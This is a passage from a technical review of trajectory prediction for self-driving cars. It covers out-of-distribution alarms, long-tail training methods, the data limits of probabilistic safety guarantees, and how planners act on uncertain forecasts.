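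*Forecasting the Past* (De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis, 2026) adds a decoder that forecasts the second half of a road user's observed track from the first half. Since the second half has already happened, the software can calculate the loss immediately. The score is the size of the loss's gradient at the decoder's last layer, which indicates how much training on this track would change the network's parameters. On *Shifts*, the score detected distribution shift with an AUROC of 71%, against 57% for a latent-density method. Calculating it took 3 to 4 ms in the paper's simulator tests.

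De Vita and colleagues also removed all left turns or all right turns from the training data of another dataset, Argoverse, and tested whether the score could detect the missing turns. The AUROC was again about 70%, but the unfamiliar tracks often had smaller gradients than the familiar ones, the reverse of the result on *Shifts*. They attribute this to unstable training after removing so much data. A developer has to choose the alarm rule before the car meets an unfamiliar situation, and so would need to know whether a large or a small score indicates one.

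Even an AUROC of 71% is too low for a useful alarm. Suppose the scores of familiar and shifted scenes follow bell curves of the same width. A threshold that flags 5% of familiar scenes would then flag only 19% of shifted ones. If one scene in 100 is shifted, about 96% of the alarms would be false.

Predictors of pedestrian behaviour also transfer poorly between datasets. In *Assessing Cross-dataset Generalization of Pedestrian Crossing Predictors*, Gesnouin, Pechberti and colleagues (2022) tested eleven networks that predict from 16 video frames whether a pedestrian will start to cross. They used the Toronto recordings (PIE) and JAAD, a collection of 346 clips also filmed from cars. All eleven networks did worse when trained on one collection and tested on the other. Some did worse than random guesses that matched how often people cross.

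Calibration was no more dependable. When the training and test data came from the same collection, temperature scaling gave one network an average expected calibration error of 0.042, the lowest of six methods. The error doubled to 0.085 when Gesnouin and colleagues averaged three copies trained on different data (PIE and two versions of JAAD). With dropout, the error rose from 0.056 to 0.078. Only a network with a probability distribution over the weights in its last layer did well, with its error falling from 0.070 to 0.042. This test probably understates the effect of a real shift, because one of the three copies was always trained on data matching the test.

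### Unfamiliar objects with familiar tracks

Any method that uses only the predictor and its input can fail when an unfamiliar object produces an ordinary-looking track. The pickup in Phoenix was being towed backwards. Its positions, velocities and headings look much like those of a reversing car, and reversing cars are common in recordings of traffic. Every network in an ensemble could therefore make the same confident mistake, and the encoder's vector could lie among those of familiar scenes. This is only one possible explanation of the Phoenix collisions.

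Guo and Su (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, created inputs of this kind by making small, physically feasible changes to recorded tracks, chosen to increase the forecast error. On highway recordings, the average errors of two predictors rose by 27% and 30%. A likelihood score could not detect the change (AUROC 48% and 53%). A latent-density method reached 78% and 81%, and a monitor that compared the forecasts with the outcomes reached 93% and 95%. Natural shifts may be easier or harder to detect than these artificial ones, but the comparison shows why it is useful to check the outcomes too.

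### Accumulating errors over time

One large error is weak evidence of a problem, because people sometimes do unlikely things. A run of large errors is stronger evidence. Guo, Banerjee and colleagues (2024), in *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, use CUSUM, a method from industrial quality control, to add up this evidence:

$$W_t = \max\!\left(0,\; W_{t-1} + \ln\frac{g(\varepsilon_t)}{f(\varepsilon_t)}\right).$$

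Here $\varepsilon_t$ is the latest forecast error, and $f$ and $g$ are the distributions of errors in familiar and unfamiliar conditions. An error adds 0.69 to the total if it is twice as likely in unfamiliar conditions as in familiar ones, and subtracts 0.69 if it is half as likely. The total never falls below zero, so an hour of good forecasts cannot build up a negative total that would delay a later alarm.

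The software raises an alarm when $W_t$ reaches a threshold $b$. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but a later warning. If $b = \ln M$, false alarms are on average at least $M$ steps apart. The average delay after a change is then roughly $b/D$ steps, where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between $g$ and $f$. In one of the tests by Guo and colleagues, on city traffic, $D$ was 0.20. With ten new errors a second, this would give the following trade-off:

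| Average time between false alarms | Threshold $b$ | Average warning delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 6.4 | 3.2 s |
| 1 hour | 10.5 | 5.2 s |
| 100 hours | 15.1 | 7.5 s |

Making false alarms 100 times rarer delays detection by only another 2.3 seconds. But even the fastest setting is too slow for the car in the driveway, where the automated car has about two seconds to act. This kind of monitor is better at detecting lasting changes, such as snowfall, a district with different driving habits or a misaligned sensor. It might also have helped with the pickup if it had kept a separate total for each road user and the forecasts had been wrong for several seconds before the collision.

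Real delays are likely to be longer than those in the table. The formula assumes independent errors, but forecasts made a tenth of a second apart cover almost the same future, so one odd manoeuvre produces a run of large errors. The car also can't calculate the average error of a three-second forecast until three seconds have passed. Checking only the first half-second would be quicker, but those positions are easy to predict even in unfamiliar conditions, so each error provides less evidence.

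The size of a normal error also depends on the road. Guo and Su found that errors fall into a low and a high group. For one predictor, 81% were in the low group on highway recordings but 58% in one set of city recordings. Their monitor keeps a separate total and threshold for each group. In synthetic sequences where traffic tended to stay in one group for a while, this shortened the average detection delay from 18.7 to 11.2 steps and lengthened the average gap between false alarms from about 1,200 to 2,200 steps. The monitor took 5.1 ms, compared with 38.7 ms for an ensemble and 29.4 ms for dropout.

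The monitor groups errors by size, so if a predictor starts failing on an easy road, the monitor may treat the larger errors as normal for a difficult one. Precision, the share of flagged samples that were flagged correctly, was low despite the high AUROC. Averaged over the possible thresholds, it was only 11% for one predictor and 20% for the other.

### What the car can do after an alarm

Research on detection has mostly evaluated the warning, not the car's response to it. Shao and colleagues and Guo and Su both leave that response to future work, so their scores do not measure how many collisions the warnings would prevent. De Vita and colleagues come closer to measuring this by using a simulated car whose planner sometimes crashed. One second before impact, their score distinguished crashes at intersections from safe drives with an AUROC of 96%. On a real road, one second would often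 be too little time to stop. A car travelling at 20 m/s would be 20 m from the obstacle, and if it then braked at 8 m/s², it would still hit the obstacle at about 9 m/s.

Because so many alarms are false, the first response should do little harm when nothing is wrong. Slowing from 20 to 15 m/s is usually safe, and it shortens the braking distance at a gentle 3 m/s² from 67 m to 38 m. If the alarm concerns a single road user, the planner can leave more space around that road user only. The planner in *Robust Conformal Prediction for Adaptive Motion Planning Among Interactive Agents* (Prashar, 2024) does this by replacing its ordinary conformal region with one that allows for distribution shift when another vehicle's behaviour departs too far from the training data.

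The car can also fall back on a simple motion model, such as constant velocity. This might have suited the towed pickup, but it is far less accurate than a trained network in ordinary traffic. Because an alarm may well be false, keeping the network's forecast and adding the simple one is safer than replacing the network's forecast. The planner can then look for a path that avoids a collision under either forecast.

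Malinin and colleagues suggest asking a remote operator for help. The operator needs time to understand the scene, so this suits a car waiting at an obstruction better than one with two seconds to decide. A fleet-wide problem such as sudden snow could also trigger alarms in hundreds of cars at once, more than the operators could handle.

Whether stopping is a safe response depends on where and how the car stops. Suppose it is travelling at 30 m/s on a motorway, with another car 30 m behind at the same speed. If it brakes at 8 m/s², and the driver behind reacts after 1.5 seconds and then brakes equally hard, the second car needs 15 m more than the gap provides to avoid a collision. Slowing at 2 m/s² leaves that driver ample room. Stopping is also dangerous on a railway crossing, just past a blind bend or halfway through a turn across traffic, where a Cruise car braked before a collision in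 June 2022. Pulling over can also cause harm, as in October 2023, when a Cruise car dragged a woman it had just hit beneath it while pulling over. The planner therefore has to identify safe stopping places before an alarm occurs, and the car may have to drive on slowly to reach one, using forecasts that the alarm has flagged as possibly unreliable.

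## Rare manoeuvres: measured performance and the limits of data

A car would need fewer alarms if its predictor handled rare manoeuvres well. There are so many kinds of rare situation, together known as the long tail, that a large fleet will keep meeting them. Several training methods from 2025 and 2026 reduce the largest forecast errors, in some tests by more than half. According to a 2021 argument, no realistic amount of driving data can make a predictor's very small probabilities reliable.

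### Three meanings of "rare"

Rao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *SAIL*, compare three ways to pick out rare cases in nuScenes, a dataset of driving in Boston and Singapore. One takes the cases in which an older predictor, Trajectron++, made its largest errors. Another takes the cases with the highest collision risk, which depends on how soon two road users would collide if both kept their present velocities. The risk score is the inverse of that time:

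$$y_r = \max_{t,j} \frac{\bigl[-(c_j - c)\cdot(v_j - v)\bigr]_+}{\|c_j - c\|^2}.$$

Here $c$ and $v$ are the position and velocity of the road user whose path the network predicts, and $c_j$ and $v_j$ are those of another road user. The score is zero when the two are moving apart. A car closing at 10 m/s on another car 20 m ahead scores 0.5 per second, which corresponds to impact in two seconds. The remaining definition measures abrupt movement by adding the largest jerk (how fast the acceleration changes) to the largest yaw rate (how fast the vehicle turns).

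The definitions pick mostly different cases. Rao and colleagues report the overlap between each pair of lists as a Jaccard similarity, the number of cases on both lists divided by the number on either. For lists of equal length, this converts to the share of one list that also appears on the other:

| Pair of definitions | Shared, top 20% of cases | Shared, top 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline error and collision risk | 19% | 3% |
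| Baseline error and abrupt movement | 23% | 9% |
| Collision risk and abrupt movement | 29% | 11% |
| Two random lists | 20% | 5% |

The most dangerous encounters are therefore no more likely than others to be among the hardest to predict, and among the top 5% they are less likely. A method that reduces the baseline's largest errors might not improve predictions for the encounters most likely to end in a crash. Rao and colleagues take the shrinking overlap as a sign that the definitions diverge in extreme cases, but the overlap between random lists also shrinks as the lists get shorter.

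The risk score can be high even when there is little danger. A car rolling at 2.5 m/s towards another whose centre is 5 m away in a queue also scores 0.5 per second, although its driver can stop easily. Results for the riskiest cases are correspondingly inconsistent between papers. In *AMD* (Rao, Liao and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same group, the final error after six seconds was 0.72 m on the riskiest 1% of nuScenes cases and 0.88 m on all cases, so the risky cases were easier to predict. In *SAIL*, the error was 1.50 m on the riskiest 1% and again 0.88 m overall.

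In *Addressing Corner Cases in Autonomous Driving*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) selected corner cases by both risk and type of event. They collected 1,120 turns, 984 congested scenes, 832 cases of abrupt braking and 456 of sudden acceleration from nuScenes scenes with a time to collision under two seconds. Their network's average error was 1.17 m on the whole dataset, 1.38 m on the turns and 1.03 to 1.05 m on the other three groups, so most of these cases were slightly easier than average by this measure. Speed probably explains part of this, because vehicles in the congested and braking groups averaged only about 10 km/h and could not stray far from the forecast. A one-metre error in a crowd can also be more dangerous than a three-metre error on an empty road.

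A developer can instead define rare cases by what happens in them. *WOD-E2E* (2025), a Waymo dataset, has categories such as cyclists losing control nearby, pedestrians crossing where weather or an obstruction hides them, and emergency vehicles blocking the road. To find unusual objects, Waymo searched the recordings with Gemini, Google's vision and language model. Such a search could find a pickup being towed backwards, which a score for abrupt movement would miss because the pickup moves steadily.

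### Tests on one predictor's worst cases

Most papers on the long tail test on the cases where the baseline's errors are largest, which favours every other predictor. Suppose two predictors are equally good, and each makes a very large error in a different 1% of cases. On the first predictor's worst 1%, the second will nearly always do better. If the researchers chose the cases by the second predictor's errors instead, the first would seem just as superior.

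Rao and colleagues recognise this problem in *SAIL* and add a test that scores each predictor on its own worst cases. On the worst 1% of cases chosen by the baseline, their network's final error was 29% lower than that of the next best method listed. When each network was scored on its own worst 1%, the advantage was 8%. The tests also differ in prediction horizon (two seconds and six) and in the competing networks, so how the cases were chosen may not explain the whole difference.

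In the second test, SAIL predicted five possible paths over a six-second horizon. The best of the five ended an average of 2.42 m from the vehicle's actual position over all cases, but 17.2 m, or several car lengths, over its worst 1%. Four other networks had errors of 18.8 to 21.9 m on their own worst 1%.

### Giving rare cases more weight

The simplest remedy is to give rare cases more weight in training, either by multiplying their loss by a factor above 1 (reweighting) or by training on them more often (resampling). Neither method adds information, and the network may memorise the few examples it has.

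Both papers by Rao and colleagues include the same comparison on recordings of pedestrian crowds. A baseline had a final error of 2.54 m on the worst 1% of cases. Reweighting reduced this to 2.47 m and resampling to 2.17 m, but resampling also raised the error on common cases from 0.26 m to 0.41 m.

In *RoCA*, Yasarla, Han and colleagues (2025) weight the error by dividing it by an estimate of each forecast's variance, so a case with four times the variance counts a quarter as much. This contradicts their statement that the weighting gives uncertain or difficult cases more influence. Any improvement on difficult cases may come from another part of the method, in which the planner learns to match a library of reference paths.

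These results are for the car's own planned path, not forecasts of other road users. For one planner, the average distance from the human driver's path fell from 0.91 m to 0.76 m over all scenes, and from 1.27 m to 0.99 m in the 689 scenes with a turn. The collision rate in the scenes with a turn fell from 0.39% to 0.28%, a difference of about one collision.

### Separating rare patterns from common ones

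A network can fail on a rare manoeuvre because its encoder turns the start of that manoeuvre into nearly the same vector as ordinary driving. The decoder then has no basis for a different forecast. Contrastive learning addresses this by adding a loss on the vectors themselves:

$$L = -\ln \frac{e^{s^+/\tau}}{e^{s^+/\tau} + \sum_i e^{s_i^-/\tau}}.$$

Here $s^+$ is the similarity between a track's vector and the vector of an altered copy of that track, $s_i^-$ is the similarity between the track's vector and that of another track $i$, and $\tau$ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the closest matches. The loss is small when a track's vector is close to that of its altered copy and far from those of other tracks. To reduce the loss, the network has to learn what distinguishes a swerve from a slight drift within the lane.

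The AMD network makes the altered copies by simplifying a track, shifting it, deleting points or keeping only part of it. It compares each track with those that are hardest to distinguish from it. At intervals during training, it also sorts the vectors into clusters and uses these as provisional labels, with weights that stop large clusters from dominating small ones. SAIL adds a small network that selects the alteration based on a case's error, risk and abruptness.

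Both papers report the final error of the closest mode, with a horizon of two seconds for nuScenes and 4.8 seconds for pedestrians. Common cases are those outside the worst 5%:

| Predictor and data | Common cases | Worst 5% | Worst 1% | Change in worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, nuScenes | 0.26 m | 2.41 m | 4.43 m | – |
| AMD, nuScenes | 0.16 m | 0.95 m | 1.66 m | −63% |
| SAIL, nuScenes | 0.19 m | 0.98 m | 1.58 m | −64% |
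| Baseline, pedestrians | 0.26 m | 1.50 m | 2.54 m | – |
| AMD, pedestrians | 0.24 m | 1.16 m | 1.75 m | −31% |
| SAIL, pedestrians | 0.25 m | 1.17 m | 1.69 m | −33% |

Unlike resampling, contrastive learning did not make common cases worse by this measure. But SAIL is only a small improvement on AMD. The 29% improvement claimed for SAIL on nuScenes comes from a comparison that excludes AMD. Compared with AMD, SAIL improves on the worst 1% of cases by 5%, and its final errors on the worst 5% and on common cases are slightly larger. For abrupt braking, lane changes and other named manoeuvres, the two papers report identical errors at four and six seconds, although they describe different networks, so those figures are not evidence that SAIL predicts such manoeuvres better.

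Scoring only the best of several modes also makes the errors look smaller than they would be for a planner. SAIL outputs 25 modes. On all nuScenes cases, its final error after six seconds was 6.45 m for a single mode, 2.42 m for the best of five and 0.88 m in the tests that apparently used all 25.

### Generating more rare cases

Synthetic scenes can give a network more variety than repeated copies of the same recording. In *Generative Active Learning for Long-tail Trajectory Prediction via Controllable Diffusion Model*, Park, Surana and colleagues (2025) train a predictor for two-thirds of the usual time, then find the road users whose paths it predicts badly. They create new versions of those scenes with a diffusion model, a network that produces realistic data by removing noise step by step.

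The more noise generation starts with, the less of the original scene survives. For a road user that the predictor got wrong, generation starts at 25% of full noise, so the new path stays close to the recorded one. It starts at 60% for road users who interact with that one and at 100% for everyone else. The rare manoeuvre therefore recurs in different surroundings. Corrections during generation keep the other vehicles on the road and prevent collisions. Park and colleagues add the new scenes to the training data, continue training, and repeat the search for large errors.

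They compared this method, GALTraj, with others on the Waymo dataset, using the same predictor, QCNet, throughout. The worst 1% in the table is a fixed set that the original predictor found hardest. The next column gives the average error along the path that each trained version exceeded in only one case in 1,000, so it does not depend on the original predictor's mistakes:

| Training method | Error on the fixed worst 1% | Error exceeded once in 1,000 cases | Final error, all cases |
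|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.81 m | 8.42 m | 0.654 m |
| Resampling | 4.30 m (−11%) | 8.01 m (−5%) | 0.668 m |
| Retraining only the decoder on balanced data | 4.45 m (−7%) | 8.42 m (0%) | 0.645 m |
| Contrastive learning | 4.12 m (−14%) | 6.71 m (−20%) | 0.613 m |
| Simulation without the noise levels and corrections | 4.56 m (−5%) | 7.91 m (−6%) | 0.612 m |
| GALTraj | 3.43 m (−29%) | 6.05 m (−28%) | 0.558 m |

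Retraining the decoder reduced errors on the old list of hard cases but did not reduce the retrained network's largest errors, which is consistent with new mistakes replacing the old ones. GALTraj improved on both measures. Error on the fixed worst 1% of cases fell by 16% on Argoverse 2, and by 24% on Waymo's data with a different predictor, MTR.

Some of what the network learns is specific to the training scenes. When Park and colleagues tested GALTraj on the scenes it had trained on, the error on the worst 1% fell by 69%, compared with 29% on new scenes. Like the artificial forecast errors used in conformal prediction, the synthetic scenes cannot add kinds of events missing from the recordings. Since the generator steers the surrounding vehicles away from collisions, the synthetic data will also under-represent encounters that end in one.

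### Bringing in general knowledge

Liao and colleagues try to use what language models have learned about the world from text for prediction. They keep a pretrained model such as GPT-2 unchanged and train a small network to convert tracks into vectors that the model can process. A router then sends each scene to several of four expert networks, which can specialise in different kinds of traffic. The system has only 120,000 trainable parameters.

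On the collected corner cases, its average errors were about 5% to 9% lower than those of the best network without a language model. Most of the benefit within the design came from the experts. Without them, the error rose from 1.38 m to 1.86 m on turns and from 1.05 m to 1.64 m on braking, which was worse than many of the networks without a language model. It is also unclear how much common sense GPT-2, a small model from 2019, can apply to vectors that encode positions and speeds. Gemini's role in *WOD-E2E* uses general knowledge more directly, because searching for an unusual object depends on knowing what the object is. The search can also run offline without a time limit.

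Neither general knowledge nor more examples will correct every large error. In some of SAIL's remaining failures, vehicles braked for hazards hidden from view or stopped at traffic lights whose state the network did not receive. This uncertainty is aleatoric for any network with the same inputs.

### The missing calibration tests

These five method papers mainly report distances, miss rates and, for the planned paths in *RoCA*, collisions. None tests calibration on the rare cases, which is a serious gap because several of the remedies can distort the probabilities.

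Suppose drivers in a certain position pull out 1% of the time, and a developer makes pull-outs ten times as common in the training data without changing the rest. The odds rise from 1:99 to 10:99, so a network that fits this data perfectly will predict a probability of 9.2%. A developer who knows the factor can correct the prediction by dividing the odds by ten. This correction is much harder with GALTraj, where the extra cases depend on the network's changing errors and a generator alters the surrounding traffic.

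Researchers cannot detect the distortion with tests that contain only rare outcomes. If they select only scenes in which a car pulled out, a predictor that forecasts a pull-out at every driveway gets the best score. A calibration test must also include all the scenes in which a car could have pulled out but waited. Without those scenes, a network may appear to be an improvement even if it makes the automated car brake needlessly several times an hour.

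### Why one in 100 million

The errors discussed so far concern the worst one case in 20, 100 or 1,000. Cheng, Murray and Burdick (2021), in *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty*, argue that safety depends on far rarer events. They consider a car that plans to stay outside the regions where other road users might go, and ask how small δ, the probability that a road user goes outside the predicted region, must be.

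If δ is 0.001 for every ten seconds of driving, the expected rate is about one safety violation every three hours. Cheng and colleagues found no value lower than this in earlier work on such guarantees, and for some methods the lowest was 0.05. From US crash data, they estimate that human drivers achieve a δ below one in 10 million. They therefore call for a δ below one in 100 million for an automated car. At 50 km/h, that limit is equivalent to one violation in about 14 million km.

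To find out whether learned regions could be that reliable, they used highD, the drone recordings of German motorways. They cut the tracks into ten-second pieces, treated the first two seconds as the input, and fitted several kinds of uncertainty model to what followed. They made three assumptions in the models' favour:

- Every test track had close matches in the training data, within 2 feet (60 cm) over the first two seconds and with similar traffic around it, so no situation was unfamiliar.
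- The model knew in advance which lane the driver would end up in.
- Only misses in the next two seconds counted, because a real planner would soon replace its plan.

Gaussian regions were accurate only down to a δ of about 1%. Below that, the observed number of misses diverged increasingly from the stated number, and Cheng and colleagues report errors of several orders of magnitude for rare events. Mixtures of two, three or four Gaussians did no better. A driver usually stays near the middle of the lane and very occasionally swerves, and a Gaussian that fits the usual driving is very inaccurate for the swerves.

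Larger regions are not an easy solution. The region that reached five standard deviations from the expected path already extended into the neighbouring lanes, so an automated car that stayed out of it could hardly drive alongside another car. More data does not help if the assumed shape is wrong. Cheng and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data. When they added uneven noise to a Gaussian, the best-fitting Gaussian produced about ten times the stated number of misses at low δ.

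They also tried a method that assumes no shape and finds the smallest convex region containing a share $1-\delta$ of the training tracks. It worked well for $\delta$ above 10% but was unreliable below that, because too few tracks lay outside the region to locate its edge. The smallest $\delta$ at which the method was accurate was inversely proportional to the amount of data. If that trend held down to $\delta = 10^{-8}$, the method would need data from trillions of kilometres of driving. All the cars and trucks in the United States together drove about five trillion kilometres in 2018.

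The projection reaches far beyond the data, so the figure is only a rough one. To show that no other method could do fundamentally better, Cheng and colleagues cite a theorem on how many examples $N$ a learner needs:

$$N = \Omega\!\left(\frac{1}{\delta}\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + \frac{d}{\delta}\right).$$

The symbol Ω means that $N$ grows at least this fast, and $d$, the VC dimension, measures how many different shapes the learner can choose between. With δ at $10^{-8}$, even a simple learner needs hundreds of millions of examples. The theorem covers the worst case, in which the learner has no reliable knowledge of the distribution, so a method that makes a correct assumption about the distribution could need less data.

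Predicting a manoeuvre instead of a region does not avoid the problem. In a small artificial example, Cheng and colleagues tried to infer which of two behaviours had produced a single measurement. When the measurements for each behaviour were spread evenly over a range, a fitted Gaussian model could not reach a confidence of $1-10^{-8}$ for any measurement.

### One overall rate or a tail for every situation

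Trillions of kilometres may seem excessive, because a much smaller test can support a failure rate of one in 100 million. If a system fails with probability $p$ in each interval, the chance of no failures in $n$ independent intervals is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p},$$

which statisticians call the rule of three. With $p = 10^{-8}$ and intervals of ten seconds, 300 million intervals without a failure are enough for 95% confidence. That is about 830,000 hours, or some 42 million km at 50 km/h. A fleet of 1,000 cars driving ten hours a day would finish in 12 weeks. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 66 million km, and strictly the count starts again whenever the developer changes the software.

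This test establishes one failure rate for one finished system, averaged over everything the fleet encountered, so it can hide a dangerous weakness in a rare situation. Suppose cars creeping at driveways make up one interval in 10,000. The 300 million intervals then include 30,000 of them, and finding no failures among these supports only a failure rate below one in 10,000. To support a rate below one in 100 million for driveways alone, the fleet would have to drive 10,000 times as far, about 420 billion km.

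Learning a region is even harder than checking one, because the developer needs many examples near the region's edge to locate it, whereas the rule of three requires only an absence of failures. In another of Cheng and colleagues' artificial tests, a million points from a single, unchanging distribution gave accurate regions only down to a δ of about 0.001. At the same ratio, a δ of $10^{-8}$ would require 100 billion points, over 300 times as many as the rule of three. A predictor has to learn regions for merges, driveways, junctions and every other kind of situation, and can share data between them only to the extent that people behave alike in them.

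### Ways to need less data

Most misses do not cause a crash. A road user who leaves the predicted region may move away from the automated car, and the planner can often react in time. If one miss in 1,000 led to a crash, a δ of $10^{-5}$ would be enough for a crash rate of $10^{-8}$, and the data requirement would fall from trillions of kilometres to billions. This is a good objection to applying the target directly to the predictor. Cheng and colleagues note that engineers rarely require such reliability from a single module, because independent backups can share the task.

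They doubt that the backups are independent for human behaviour, and the recalls support that doubt. A driver who swerves suddenly is hard to predict and also leaves little time to brake. About one in 220 of Cruise's pedestrian conflicts was a collision, though not all of the conflicts involved a wrong forecast. Both of Waymo's reported encounters with the towed pickup were collisions. A developer would have to measure the share separately for different kinds of miss. Even a δ of $10^{-5}$ is far below the 1% at which the Gaussian models began to fail.

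**Simulation can make rare events common.** In importance sampling, engineers simulate a dangerous behaviour much more often than it occurs and then correct for this. If $p(x)$ is the real probability of scenario $x$ and $q(x)$ its probability in the simulator, the estimated crash rate over $n$ runs is

$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\text{crash in run } i]\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}.$$

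Suppose a driver pulls out into a dangerously short gap once in a million encounters, and the simulator includes this in half its runs. If 100 of 10,000 runs end in a crash caused by this manoeuvre, each counts as two millionths of a crash, and the estimated rate is two in 100 million encounters. Observing 100 such crashes on the road would take about five billion encounters.

The saving applies mainly to evidence about the car. The engineers still have to know how often people pull out into short gaps. If the true figure is one in 100,000 rather than one in a million, the crash rate is ten times the estimate. They also have to know how people pull out, for example whether they stop halfway when they notice the approaching car.

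**Extrapolation can extend a tail beyond the data.** Extreme value theory, which hydrologists use to estimate the height of a once-in-1,000-years flood, gives a general formula for large errors. For many distributions, the probability that an error $X$ above a high threshold $u$ exceeds it by more than $x$ is approximately

$$P(X > u + x \mid X > u) \approx \left(1 + \frac{\xi x}{s}\right)^{-1/\xi},$$

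where the scale $s$ and the shape $\xi$ come from the largest errors on record. This is much more flexible than a Gaussian, but the result is very sensitive to $\xi$. Suppose 100 of 10,000 errors exceed 2 m, the scale is 0.5 m and the best estimate of $\xi$ is 0. The region for a δ of $10^{-8}$ then has a radius of 8.9 m. With 100 large errors, however, the 95% interval for $\xi$ runs from about −0.2 to 0.2, and the corresponding radii run from 4.3 m to 39 m.

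The formula also assumes that the rarest errors follow the same pattern as less rare ones. Errors at the 1% level may come from drivers who brake a little harder than usual, while errors at the one-in-100-million level may come from a driver who has lost consciousness or a vehicle being towed backwards.

Cheng and colleagues favour using rules that limit what people do. They propose contracts that combine learned patterns with such limits, for example that a driver who yields to a merging vehicle will not then speed up to hit it. If everyone obeyed these limits, the planner could ignore any behaviour they exclude, and nobody would have to estimate its probability.

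But several of the crashes described earlier, including those in Tempe in 2018 and San Francisco in 2023, involved people who broke a traffic rule. A planner that relies on traffic rules therefore requires an estimate of how often people break them, which again means measuring rare behaviour. A later section covers planners that rely on physical limits, such as tyre grip, which hold whether or not people obey the rules.

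## How the planner acts on an uncertain forecast

The planner has to choose a path and speed many times a second, even when the forecast is poor. The same error in a forecast probability may not change one planner's choice but may lead another to choose a path that ends in a crash. A developer therefore has to judge a predictor together with the planner that uses it.

### What the predictor passes on

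The predictor can pass its forecast to the planner in several formats. Each leaves out something that could matter in the driveway scene:

| Format | In the driveway scene | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Likeliest path | The car stops at the kerb | Every other future, and how likely this one is |
| Weighted modes | It stops (70%) or pulls out (30%) | Futures that resemble none of the modes |
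| Region | An area that contains the car with 95% probability | How likely each part of the area is, and where the car goes in the other 5% of cases |
| Occupancy map | For each square of a grid, the probability that a road user is there at each moment | Which squares belong to the same future |
| Confidence flag | The forecast is unreliable | What the car might do instead |

The occupancy map does not show whether probabilities at different times belong to the same future, which is the least obvious of the omissions. Suppose the map gives a 30% probability of a car in the lane after two seconds, and again after three. The lane is blocked at one or both times in 30% of cases if the same future accounts for both figures, but in 60% if two separate futures do.

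Each weighted mode describes one complete future, but the modes help the planner only if they include the dangerous one. *Mode Collapse Happens* (Hugenholtz, 2024) tested four predictors on pairs of vehicles in nuScenes whose paths merged or crossed. Sometimes all of a predictor's modes had the vehicles passing in the same order, and in some cases no mode had the right order even just before the vehicles met. Distance scores can hide this failure. The paper illustrates this with two predictors that have similar average errors, only one of which predicts the interaction correctly.

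### Minimising expected cost

A planner that receives weighted modes can choose the action with the lowest average cost:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \sum_k p_k\, C(a,k),$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of mode $k$ and $C(a,k)$ is the cost of action $a$ if that mode happens.

Suppose that in the driveway scene a collision costs 1,000 and braking costs 5. Continuing leads to a collision if the other car pulls out. Steering behind it, into the space it would leave, leads to a collision if it stops. With $p$ as the probability of pulling out, the costs are:

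| Action | Other car pulls out | Other car stops | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 1,000 | 0 | $1{,}000\,p$ |
| Steer behind | 0 | 1,000 | $1{,}000\,(1-p)$ |
| Brake | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Braking is best for any $p$ between 0.005 and 0.995. If the predictor assigns a probability of 0.998 to a car pulling out, the planner calculates an expected cost of 2 for steering and therefore steers. But if cars in such scenes pull out only 90% of the time, the true expected cost of steering is 100, compared with 5 for braking. Zoox's collision in Las Vegas may have followed this pattern.

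A larger calibration error can be harmless. If the predictor gives 0.6 when the true probability is 0.9, the error is 30 percentage points, about three times the error that made the car steer, but the planner still brakes, as it should. Calibration matters most near the thresholds where the planner changes its choice, and it is hard to check there. By the rule of three, a developer needs about 600 forecasts above 0.995, with no car stopping, to show with 95% confidence that steering is justified.

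Real planners compare far more than three actions. *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens, 2026) describes a planner for a simulated robot among pedestrians. The planner generates 400 random variations of its previous plan, scores each over the next two seconds, and averages them, giving the most weight to those with the best scores. The score includes a penalty proportional to the predicted collision probability. The robot carries out only the first command of the averaged plan, and the planner repeats the calculation 20 times a second.

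### Limiting the probability of a collision

A developer who does not want to put a price on a collision can limit its probability instead. The planner then looks for the cheapest action that satisfies a chance constraint:

$$\min_a\, C(a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(\text{collision} \mid a) \le \varepsilon.$$

With a limit ε of 1%, the car in the driveway scene may continue if $p$ is at most 0.01 and may steer if $p$ is at least 0.99. Otherwise it must brake. A planner that minimises expected cost would make the same choices if a collision cost 500, so the limit still implies a cost for a collision. The limit does not protect against a miscalibrated forecast either. If the forecast $p$ is 0.998, the car still steers, even though the true collision probability is 10%.

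The limit on collision probability has to cover every road user at every time step. *Chance-Constrained Trajectory Planning with Multimodal Environmental Uncertainty* (Ren, Ahn and Kamgarpour, 2025) divides it equally among them. With a 5% limit, eight vehicles and 16 time steps, each vehicle gets about 0.04% per step. If the errors are Gaussian, this smaller share increases the required margin from 1.6 to 3.4 standard deviations.

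The planner also has to divide the limit among the modes:

$$\sum_k \pi_k\, \varepsilon_k = \varepsilon,$$

where $\pi_k$ is the probability of mode $k$ and $\varepsilon_k$ is the collision probability that the planner accepts if that mode happens. Ren and colleagues give every mode the same limit in their simulations. The weights then have no effect, which protects the car from wrong weights but makes an unlikely mode as restrictive as a likely one. An unequal division can be dangerous. If the limit is 5% and pulling out has a probability of 4%, the planner could spend most of the limit on that mode and ignore it entirely.

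A chance constraint also treats a scraped bumper and a side-on crash alike. Ren and colleagues instead limit the conditional value at risk, which is the average violation in the worst cases. With a 5% limit and Gaussian errors, this raises the margin from 1.64 to 2.06 standard deviations.

### One first move for several futures

A single plan for the whole horizon ignores the fact that the car will know more in a second or two. Contingency planning takes this into account. The planner prepares a plan for each future but requires all of them to start with the same commands. Bouzidi, Derajic and colleagues (2025), in *Reachability-Based Contingency Planning against Multi-Modal Predictions with Branch MPC*, write this as

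$$\min \sum_s \pi_s \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} J(z_{k,s}, u_{k,s}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad u_{k,i} = u_{k,j} \ \text{ for all } i, j \text{ and } k \le k_b.$$

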